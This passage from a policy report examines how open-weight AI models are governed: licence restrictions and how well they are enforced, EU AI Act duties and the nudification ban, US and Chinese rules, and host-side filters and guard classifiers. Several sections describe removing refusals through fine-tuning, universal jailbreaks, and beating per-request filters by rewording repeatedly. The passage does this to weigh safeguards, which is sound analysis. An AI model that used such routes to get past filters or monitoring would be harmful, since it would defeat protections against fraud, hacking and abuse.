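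The scammer's breach is much harder to detect, because it happens on a private computer and the victims see only the website. Investigators who find the scammer may never learn which model produced the material. Even if the developer finds out, someone already risking prison for fraud has little reason to worry about losing a licence.

If the scammer uses the host's service instead, the host can close the account under its own terms of service, whatever licence the model has. RAIL matters here only because it requires the host to have such terms.

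A licence therefore works best against businesses with something to lose. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) similarly concludes that RAIL licences may keep companies from using a model in ways its developer did not intend, but it regards them as a way to establish norms rather than as binding contracts.

### Why open-source licences allow every field of use

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that forbid use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. In 2024 the OSI published a separate definition for AI, which sets conditions for using, studying, modifying and sharing AI systems. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that there is still no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to model weights.

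RAIL licences and the licences for Llama 4, Kimi K3, Devstral 2 and FLUX all fail the OSI's open-source test because each forbids some uses or excludes some users. Such restrictions can also make a model ineligible for some exemptions that EU law reserves for models with free and open licences.

A practical reason for the rule is that developers build products from many components. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, a company would have to satisfy all the lists at once, including any that were vague or contradicted each other. Existing software tools are little help. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* that the usual systems for checking licence compatibility cannot represent a ban on, say, military use.

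People also disagree about which uses are harmful. FLUX's non-commercial licence forbids military use and research on surveillance. Many people would support those bans, but armed forces might want to use an image model to train staff to recognize enemy equipment, and a civil liberties group might want to study how surveillance systems fail. A permissive licence leaves such questions to lawmakers, who can change the rules for everyone. Restrictions also mostly burden law-abiding users, because criminals can ignore them.

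Supporters of restrictions reply that ordinary open-source software did not raise the same problem. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that training a large model takes so much data and computing power that most people can build on one only if its developer shares it. Sharing it also allows uses the developer never intended. Licensing has an established legal framework, so developers could start using it without waiting for new laws. According to the paper, enforcement has limits, but restrictions should encourage responsible use once they become normal.

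The explanation that accompanies the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argues that a restriction can deter misuse even if nobody is actively enforcing it, because users have to consider that the owner could decide to enforce it later. It also warns that restrictions alone might not be enough against some misuses.

A licence could plausibly deter a company whose lawyers read it before its engineers use the model, but it is much less likely to deter an anonymous person with a private copy. Its restrictions add most to existing law where a use is harmful but legal. For example, a developer can forbid a kind of surveillance that the law permits, and a company may comply. A licence adds very little to the laws against fraud or making a biological weapon.

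The drafting of these licences has also raised doubts about their purpose. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) questions how far the licence was meant to stop unethical uses rather than express ethical concern, and suggests that the terms could have done more. The CreativeML version has no clause requiring deletion after a breach, which supports that criticism.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

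Software licences usually depend on copyright. The owner allows copying on certain conditions, and someone who breaks a condition closely connected to the owner's rights may be infringing copyright. Breaching even a permissive licence can have serious consequences. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Milan court's ruling that a company lost its rights under a version of the BSD licence by failing to comply with it, which made the company's commercial distribution an infringement.

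Model weights may not have the same protection. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright protects works by human authors, while a training process produces the weights. Even if a court accepted the developer as the author, it would probably treat the weights as functional and therefore outside copyright. The developer could then find it hard to sue users for infringement. Their analysis concerns American law, and courts elsewhere could rule differently.

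The developer might still be able to sue for breach of contract, but a contract generally binds only people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" on a download page has probably agreed, but someone who gets the file from a friend, or downloads a copy whose publisher removed the licence, may not have.

This is a good reason to put a consent page in front of the download, as Black Forest Labs does. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of Swiss open models, describes a similar arrangement in which the download page records each user's agreement to the acceptable use policy. The team does not claim that its practices are legally sufficient. A consent page gives the developer evidence against people who download the model directly, but it makes the release somewhat less open, because users can no longer get the model anonymously from the official page.

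### How often the restrictions reach the next user

Restrictions can only influence people who know about them, and they often disappear when someone builds on a model. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 study traced about 7,000 popular Hugging Face models into some 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It checked the code to confirm that each project used the model and did not just mention it. Where the model had an AI-specific licence with use restrictions, the project kept that type of licence in only 0.4% of the links between models and projects. Across all types of licence, projects replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones in 35.5% of the links.

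Their 2026 study used a different sample of 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application. Applications kept the model's AI-specific licence in 4.2% of cases. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence had dropped the AI-specific one.

These figures count licence labels, so they do not measure misuse or even proven breaches. An application may have the user's computer download the model from Hugging Face, which still displays the original licence. Its programmer may also think that the application's licence covers only their own code. But Jewitt and colleagues found that AI-specific licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, even when the application's code has another licence. A user who sees only an MIT label has no warning that the model's licence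 forbids some uses.

There is less evidence about fine-tuned models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million models on Hugging Face and looked at cases where a modified model had a different licence from the original. It ordered the licences so that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, mostly from restrictive to permissive. Seven of the first eight licences in that order were versions of the Gemma, Llama or RAIL terms. These figures cover only models whose licence changed, so they do not show how many modified models keep the original restrictions.

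The researchers suggest that market pressure towards openness influences developers more than the threat of legal action. Ignorance of the terms may also matter, since many people who publish fine-tuned models are hobbyists. Google's old terms required them to pass on the full agreement, state that they had modified the files and include a notice in a separate file. A developer that wants its restrictions to last could make compliance easier by supplying a ready-made notice. It could also search download sites for modified copies with the wrong licence, which is much easier than searching for misuse.

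### Enforcement without a court

A download site can enforce a licence without anyone going to court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the licence of a project from which the model derived. They concluded that people were clearly using the model for political purposes, which that licence did not allow.

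The case shows that a restriction can apply to a modified model and lead to its removal. The original developer wrote the restriction, but Hugging Face decided what it meant. The case also shows the risk of broad wording. A synthetic singing voice is far less dangerous than a working cyberattack, and a ban on political use can remove satire as easily as deception.

Black Forest Labs says it sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models, and escalates them when necessary. It does not say how many it has sent or how often they succeed. Such requests can work against a public website that offers to undress people in photographs, because the site needs a web host and usually a way to take payments. They cannot reach someone who makes the same images at home, unless that person publishes them.

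## Legal duties when an open-weight model earns money

A developer chooses its licence terms and decides whether to enforce them. Public law applies whatever the licence says, but the licence can change which legal duties the developer has. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets rules for "general-purpose" AI models and exempts some open-source developers from some of those rules.

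### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and supplies it in the EU under its own name. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, even if it gives the model away, as long as this is part of a commercial activity. Uploading weights to a download site counts as supplying them, and the developer, not the site, is the provider.

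These interpretations come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computing. The rules exclude models that pass this threshold but can do only a narrow task, and one of the Commission's examples is turning text into speech. Many voice-cloning models are therefore not covered. Models of proteins and genomes probably aren't either, because they generate none of the listed kinds of output.

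### What open-source release spares

The Act has three levels of duty. An open-source developer can qualify for the lightest only if its model does not pose "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
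| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks | No | No | Yes |

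The exemption exists because published weights, together with information about the model's design and use, already make the model fairly transparent. But they reveal little about the training data, so the exemption never covers the copyright policy or the summary of that data.

None of the first five duties requires a developer to prevent misuse. A company could publish a model below the systemic-risk level with no refusal training and still meet them. The documentation duty comes closest, because it lets the authorities ask how the developer tested the model and what the results were. However, the exemption removes this duty, among others.

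The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, kept the core duties and dates, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

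### How a licence or a fee can cost the exemption

To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture and enough information for others to use it. The licence must also let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must not charge for any of this.

The guidelines list four kinds of licence term that disqualify a model:

- limits to non-commercial or research use
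- bans on redistributing the model or its parts
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users
- requirements to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

Llama 4's limit of 700 million monthly users falls under the third item on the list. Kimi K3's limit is based on revenue, which is not on the list, but K3 fails the payment condition. The Commission treats a model as monetised if it is free for some people but costs money for businesses or "over a certain scale".

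A model is also monetised if users can reach it only through the developer's own paid or advertising-funded website, or if they must buy support to use it. The guidelines allow optional paid services and premium versions with advanced features, provided the model remains free and fully usable without them. They do not mention a paid API offered alongside a free download, but it fits this description well. A developer can therefore publish weights under the MIT licence, sell hosting, keep a stronger model for paying customers and still qualify.

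If people must hand over personal data to get the model, the Commission treats this like a payment unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. This affects the consent pages that some developers require before a download. The guidelines allow reasonable identity checks that don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. But a developer that passes contact details from these pages to its sales team could lose the exemption.

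The guidelines are less consistent about forbidden uses. One paragraph says that a licence should not restrict use, except through terms about attribution and sharing under comparable conditions. A later paragraph allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria that do not single out particular groups.

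A short ban on weapons development or child sexual abuse material would probably be compatible with the EU's open-source exemption. The long lists in RAIL licences are harder to judge. For example, CreativeML Open RAIL-M's ban on medical advice would be difficult to defend as proportionate. A developer that wants both the exemption and some restrictions should keep the list short and be able to name the serious risk behind each item. The Open Source Initiative's definition is stricter, so a model can qualify for the EU exemption and still fail that definition.

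### Four releases classified

Suppose four companies based outside the EU each publish a language model. Training computation is commonly estimated as six operations per weight per training token. The first three models each have 30 billion weights and were trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations per model. The fourth has 300 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.7 × 10²⁵. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold only the fourth model exceeds.

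| Release | Does it qualify? | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| MIT licence, with an optional paid API | Yes | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Free below $20 million in revenue, paid above | No, because use above a certain scale costs money | Also documentation, information for customers and an EU representative |
| Free for research, paid for business | No, because of both the licence and the fee | The same as the revenue-limited model |
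| MIT licence, above the systemic-risk threshold | No, whatever the licence | All of these, plus the systemic-risk duties |

For the second and third companies, losing the exemption mostly means more paperwork. A company that sells licences to businesses probably writes much of the documentation for its customers anyway, so the licence income may easily justify the extra work. The paperwork may be a bigger burden for a small developer with few paying customers.

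The fourth company has these duties whichever licence it chooses. The exemption therefore gives small and medium-sized developers, but not the makers of the most capable models, a reason to choose permissive terms.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

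The developer can argue that its model does not belong in this category because it is less capable than the most advanced models. That comparison changes as the best models improve, much like the upper tier in DeepSeek's policy. But the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a capable model from the category. This is the right approach for open weights, because users can remove most of those safeguards. The safeguards still count towards the separate duty to reduce the risk.

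Developers must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout the model's life. Once the weights are public, a developer can do little more than warn users, issue a safer version or stop distributing the old one. The Commission can also ask the developer to recall the model, but a recall would not remove private copies either. The duty therefore has the most effect before publication, when the developer can still withhold the weights.

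Anyone who modifies a model can also become a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation, so someone who publishes a copy without them will probably have none of these duties, even though the change matters a great deal for misuse.

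The Commission justifies the limit partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This seems to imply that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, a risk assessment for a model with systemic risk should assume that people will remove its refusals. The worst-case tests described earlier are a good way to find out what happens when they do.

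### The ban on "nudification" systems

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without their consent. The ban is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The Act's general exception for systems released under open-source licences does not apply to banned practices.

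A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if the system meets all of these conditions:

- producing the material is a reasonably foreseeable and repeatable result
- it does not take "significant technical modification" to get that result
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report

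The regulation's introductory text lists example safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, and ways to detect and report abuse. Safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. For a published image model, cleaning the training data is probably the most useful safeguard, since a user cannot switch it off. A filter included with the download may satisfy the law for an ordinary user, but anyone running the weights can leave it out.

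When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how it was released. The text gives "open-source releases" as an example, which suggests that lawmakers did not expect developers to repair copies they cannot reach. A developer could still fix the next version, stop distributing a faulty one and ask download sites to remove copies adapted for abuse.

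Someone who adapts the model for nudification and offers the result as an app breaks the ban directly, because nudification is the app's purpose. An organization that uses any system to make the material also breaks it. The Act mostly does not cover private individuals, because it does not count personal, non-professional use as deployment, but criminal law can still apply to them.

The hardest question for the original developer is what counts as a significant modification. Retraining an image model on thousands of pictures probably does. But people also share small add-on files that change what a model can draw, and a user may need only a few clicks to load one. The regulation does not say whether significance depends on the skill it took to make the file or the skill it takes to use it, which is almost none. If loading the file is not a significant modification, the developer of a popular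 image model may have to guard against add-ons made by others. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Campaigners disagree about how far the ban should go. Before its adoption, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that it could overreach, particularly for open-source AI. It argued that a provider with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak its system. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones. In *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues call for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. They searched 200 websites and found 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women,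 depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. In 22 cases, the site's page about the politician linked to AI generation tools.

Making a developer liable for every adapted copy of its model would hold it responsible for things it cannot control, and might end the publication of capable image models. But a developer that has done nothing to keep its model from making these images has less of an excuse, because it could have cleaned the training data before release.

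The ban also affects testing. To find out whether its model can produce child sexual abuse material, a developer may have to generate some, which is normally a crime. The regulation allows such tests where national law provides a defence, so the developer needs legal advice in each country before it starts.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Such a company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000.

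Enforcement has just begun. When the European Parliament voted in June, only eight member states had named the authorities that would enforce the ban, ComplexDiscovery reports. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites would be the easiest targets because their purpose is obvious and they need customers to find them.

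Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. The duty already covered systems launched since August 2026, and the grace period for older ones ended on 2 December. If separate software adds the mark, someone who runs the weights without that software gets unmarked output.

### American rules on testing and disclosure

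The United States has no comparable federal law for open-weight models. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework under which companies submit their most capable models for government testing before release. The framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American companies' open-weight models, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, The Wall Street Journal).

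The exemption protects American open-weight developers from delay, but it limits testing to closed models, whose mistakes are easier to correct because a company can still fix or withdraw them after release. The exemption does less harm while open models remain well behind the best closed ones at hacking, as Kimi K3 was in July. The case for it would be much weaker if an American company planned to publish an open model that matched the best closed ones at hacking.

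State law can still apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, makes no exception for open weights. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A large American company could therefore be exempt from the White House tests but still have to explain publicly how it assessed the risks of a release. The law mainly requires disclosure and does not set a level of danger above which a developer must keep the weights private.

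### Export controls after publication

Export controls let a government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. They are poorly suited to published weights because American export rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain freely, and copies may already be in dozens of countries by the time officials object.

A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it did not cover weights that developers had published. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

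Governments have more influence over what people need in order to use the weights. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs powerful servers, so controls on advanced chips can limit who can run it at scale, but they do little about a model that fits on a laptop. A government could also block the agreements that large hosts need with Moonshot, though not the use of private copies.

### China's rules for public services

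China regulates AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for people in mainland China. Providers must prevent illegal content, act against users who break the law and correct the model when a problem appears. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

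These rules cover DeepSeek's and Moonshot's hosted services in China, but they do not require a company that downloads the weights in Germany or Brazil to filter anything. A Chinese developer can therefore run a heavily controlled service at home while foreign users run the same model without those controls. DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights addresses part of this gap, but the policy is voluntary.

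Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the country's top models. Such a limit could stop developers from publishing the weights of future models, but it could not recall weights already abroad. It would also affect the many lawful users of Chinese open-weight models. Businesses that depend on these models would keep the versions they have but might not get new ones.

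## Hosted services and safety tools for business customers

A developer that hosts its open-weight model and sells access to it can still control how people use the hosted version. According to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), published on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, DeepSeek treats the filters around its website and API as a separate layer that supplements the model's safety training. 刘, a journalist at 第一财经, notes that these filters do not come with the weights, so businesses that use the model elsewhere have to rely on another company's controls or set up their own.

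### What a developer can do on its own service

Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", let a developer give different customers different access. For example, a developer could let an established security company ask for exploit code but block the same request from an anonymous account. AISI explains that these checks also help the developer monitor how people use the system. An email address and a payment card are much weaker proof of identity than a verified company registration, and the card may be stolen.

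Service-level filters work best when they check answers as well as requests, because an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful answer. These filters can make a model considerably harder to jailbreak, as Concordia AI found with DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), seven of the study's 36 evaluations covered jailbreak attacks, and the results matter for companies that prefer to host models themselves.

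Filters on closed models fail too. The Next Web reports that the safety organization FAR.AI found hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can patch such weaknesses. A company hosting an open-weight model can do the same, but only for people who use the model through its service.

China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse, according to Stanford researcher Graham Webster, cited in The Next Web. A Chinese service can therefore comply with strict rules at home and still have weak filters against cyberattacks.

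Account monitoring can reveal a pattern that a filter misses. For example, a user might ask about a company's email system, then for a list of its managers, then for a polite password-reset message. Each request may look harmless, but together they could be preparation for a phishing attack. To notice this, the service has to keep some record of earlier requests, and many business customers do not want it to.

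The developer can then warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. But with an open-weight model, a banned customer can move to another host or download the weights. A ban is a bigger obstacle with a model as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run privately.

### The same model on AWS, Microsoft and Together AI

Other hosts can also close customers' accounts, but their filters and the records they keep vary. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers open-weight and closed models through its Bedrock service and monitors some of the closed ones more closely.

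According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days for automated checks if a classifier flags it. This rule does not apply to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. For Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged exchanges. Some customers can get exemptions from these retention rules. AWS does not share the retained material with the model's developer.

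The difference probably reflects bargaining power. Anthropic can make monitoring a condition of selling its closed models through AWS, but a developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence has given up that leverage. The contract terms differ in a similar way. For Alibaba's Qwen models, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* adds only the models' own licences. Customers who use Claude must also follow Anthropic's usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and what they are doing.

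AWS's own rules cover every model, and it can suspend customers who break them. It also checks images for child sexual abuse material, which it can block and report. AWS wrote in an earlier version of its abuse-detection page that it may also run classifiers on other companies' models, including versions that customers have fine-tuned. Customers can't tell from this wording whether a particular request is checked.

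AWS sells a configurable filter called Bedrock Guardrails. When it began offering DeepSeek-R1 as a managed service in 2025, it recommended that customers use Guardrails but left the set-up to them, according to Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* (2025). AWS notes in its advice to customers that logging is also off by default. A business that sets up neither has no filter suited to its product and no record to consult after an incident.

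Microsoft's defaults are stronger in this respect. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of Microsoft's Foundry platform, describes filters that check for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and rate severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, they block content rated medium or above for text models and low or above for image models. Customers can switch the filters off, and the filters do not run automatically for customers who connect through certain other APIs.

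These categories cover only part of the misuse described in this report. The sexual category includes child exploitation and the violence category includes weapons, but neither hacking nor fraud has a category. A request for exploit code may contain nothing hateful, sexual or violent. Microsoft also screens prompts for jailbreak attempts by default, but a user doesn't need a jailbreak if the model will answer a plainly worded request. The filters check only the text for two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept pictures.

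The rules on a single platform can depend on who runs the model. Microsoft's customers can use Kimi K3 through another company, Fireworks AI. Microsoft's *FW Kimi K3* warns that this is a non-Microsoft product, that customer data leaves Microsoft's systems and that different compliance rules apply. A company that has approved Microsoft as a supplier therefore needs to check Fireworks separately.

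Together AI specializes in running open models. Its terms of May 2026 forbid unlawful content and material that encourages crime. The company reserves the right to monitor use and to suspend a customer for breaking the rules or to prevent a credible risk of harm, but these rights do not oblige it to filter anything. Customers must also follow each model's licence, which takes priority if it conflicts with Together AI's terms.

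| Host | Checks on open-weight models | What the customer decides |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock | AWS may run abuse classifiers and checks images for child abuse material | Whether to set up Guardrails and logging |
| Microsoft Foundry (classic) | Filters for four kinds of content are on by default | Whether to change or switch off the filters |
| Together AI | The company may monitor use | Whether the company stores prompts and answers |

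Together AI customers can choose zero data retention, which means the company does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. Some hosts advertise this as standard. DeepInfra, for example, lists a zero-retention policy among the features of its service for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Zero retention protects confidential data, and a filter can still block a request as it arrives. But nobody can later review a month of requests to see whether an account was preparing an attack. A host could keep a count of flags for each account without storing the text, which would allow some monitoring with less loss of privacy.

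### What "certified partner" means at Moonshot

The Kimi K3 licence gives special treatment to people who use the model through Moonshot AI's "certified inference partners". The licence does not define this term or require the partners to filter requests, check identities or report misuse, though businesses might expect a certified host to have the developer's safeguards.

Moonshot tests how well other companies run its models. It found that the same model often scored worse on outside hosts than on its own API, sometimes because hosts used the wrong settings. In response, it published the Kimi Vendor Verifier, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. One of the tool's six tests checks that the host enforces the right settings. The others cover reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, mathematics, calling outside tools and writing software. Moonshot plans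 to keep a public ranking of the results.

None of the six tests in Moonshot's verification measures whether a host blocks harmful requests. Moonshot could add such a test fairly easily, using harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that look similar. The full verification already takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, and a few thousand short requests would probably add little to that time.

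Moonshot's other partner scheme covers sales and installation. Caixin's *Moonshot AI Expands Enterprise Push Through IT Services Partnerships* (2026) describes the scheme, launched in September, in which Moonshot's engineers work in joint teams with IT companies to install Kimi at clients' sites. Private contracts under either scheme may contain safety duties, but a customer should ask to see them before treating "certified" as a sign of protection against misuse.

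### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

Hosted fine-tuning services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker run on the provider's computers, so the provider can inspect the training examples, the settings and the requests customers later send to the fine-tuned model.

Some misuse would be obvious from the training data, such as thousands of examples of an assistant explaining how to make a weapon. But harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so the provider needs to check the finished model as well. It can send the model the same harmful requests before and after training and compare the responses. AWS's earlier documentation describes a similar check, in which automated tests could fail a fine-tuning job if the new model's answers conflicted with the original developer's licence or policies, and the customer might still have to pay for the job.

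A separate filter is especially useful here because training the main model does not change the filter. The provider can keep using the filter with the altered model, and can also stop the training or close the account. The provider loses this control if customers can download the trained weights, so a buyer or regulator should ask whether the service allows downloads.

The importance of the extra risk that Thinking Machines acknowledges depends on whether the model's weights are already public. If they are, someone who wants to misuse the model could train it elsewhere, and the service mainly saves them the trouble of finding and running hardware, which is considerable for a model with trillions of weights. If the weights are private, the service creates a new kind of access. The provider should then base its decision on a worst-case test of the model after training, since customers may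 be able to produce something similar.

The checks also reduce privacy for honest customers. A company's training data may include its most confidential documents, and a provider that inspects the data cannot promise never to look at them.

### From a written policy to a blocked request

Many service-level filters use a guard classifier, a separate model that judges whether text or images break a policy. Some guard classifiers have a fixed list of categories. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, labels a conversation as safe or unsafe and names the type of hazard. Newer ones let the business write its own policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, reads the policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content complies before giving a label. Its two versions, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, are both available on Bedrock, according to AWS's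 *OpenAI* model list.

Mistral's Shieldstral is much smaller, with 3 billion weights, and can run on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the business sends the model instructions about the context and how strict to be, a yes-or-no question, and the content to judge. The question might be "Does this message ask for help tricking someone into revealing a password?"

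Shieldstral calculates a number for "yes" and another for "no", and a standard formula turns the two into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the number for "yes" is 2 and the number for "no" is 0, the score is about 0.88. The business chooses a threshold above which it acts. It would block this message at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

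The wording of the policy matters as much as the threshold. An online shop can reasonably block every request for a phishing message, but a company that trains staff to recognize phishing needs to write such messages. Its policy might allow messages that name invented companies but forbid those that name real ones.

To teach Shieldstral such distinctions, Mistral had a language model rewrite safe texts so that each broke one policy but not a very similar one. The Decoder reports that this synthetic data raised the classifier's F1 score by 23.3 percentage points in a validation test with detailed categories. (F1 combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.)

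Mistral says that Shieldstral matches or beats open guard models up to seven times its size. Mistral ran these comparisons itself, so they give buyers a reason to try the model but don't prove the claim. On policies that were not in its training data, Shieldstral did worse than two classifiers that reason before answering. Reasoning takes more computing, and The Decoder points out that the extra computing adds up because every request passes through the classifier.

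There is less independent evidence about guard classifiers. Concordia's test measured DeepSeek's whole set of safeguards under attack and did not compare classifiers, so a business cannot use the results to judge whether Shieldstral or Llama Guard would suit its product. AWS advises customers to test models with data that represents their workload, and the same advice applies to classifiers.

Businesses that buy or download a classifier also have some work to do themselves. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* notes that the company does not offer Shieldstral through an API, so customers must run it themselves. A business without technical staff may be safer with a host's ready-made filter than with a better classifier that nobody maintains.

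### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are correct. Harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate produces more than ten false alarms for every correct flag. If only 0.01% of requests were harmful, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. A vendor's test may not reveal this problem, because test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic.

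A small business with 100,000 requests a month would get 1,094 flags. Spending two minutes on each would take an employee about 36 hours, or most of a working week. Blocking every flagged request automatically would save that time but turn away 999 legitimate requests a month. The business might also have to pay for the blocked requests, since Microsoft charges for both the filter and the model when its filter blocks something.

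A single flag is a poor reason to ban a customer. An innocent customer who sends 50 requests has about a 40% chance of at least one flag if the errors are random. In practice they are not, and a security consultant or a nurse may trigger the filter every day.

The business can use a slower, more accurate classifier to recheck only the flagged requests. Suppose the second classifier confirms 95% of the correct flags and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. Of the original million requests, about 900 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones would remain flagged, so nearly half the flags would be right. But the service would now miss almost 100 harmful requests instead of 50. The improvement will be smaller if both classifiers make the same mistakes.

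The harm from a missed request depends on what the product can do. A business whose assistant can only answer questions about invoices can block unrelated requests and tolerate some mistakes. If the assistant can run code or send messages, the business should limit those abilities directly, because no detection threshold will catch every harmful request.

The 5% miss rate is also more serious when someone keeps rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of success. People who study the filter's responses may do better than that. Counting repeated flags on an account can stop a persistent user before they succeed, which a filter that judges each request separately cannot do.

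### Watermarks and labels on generated content

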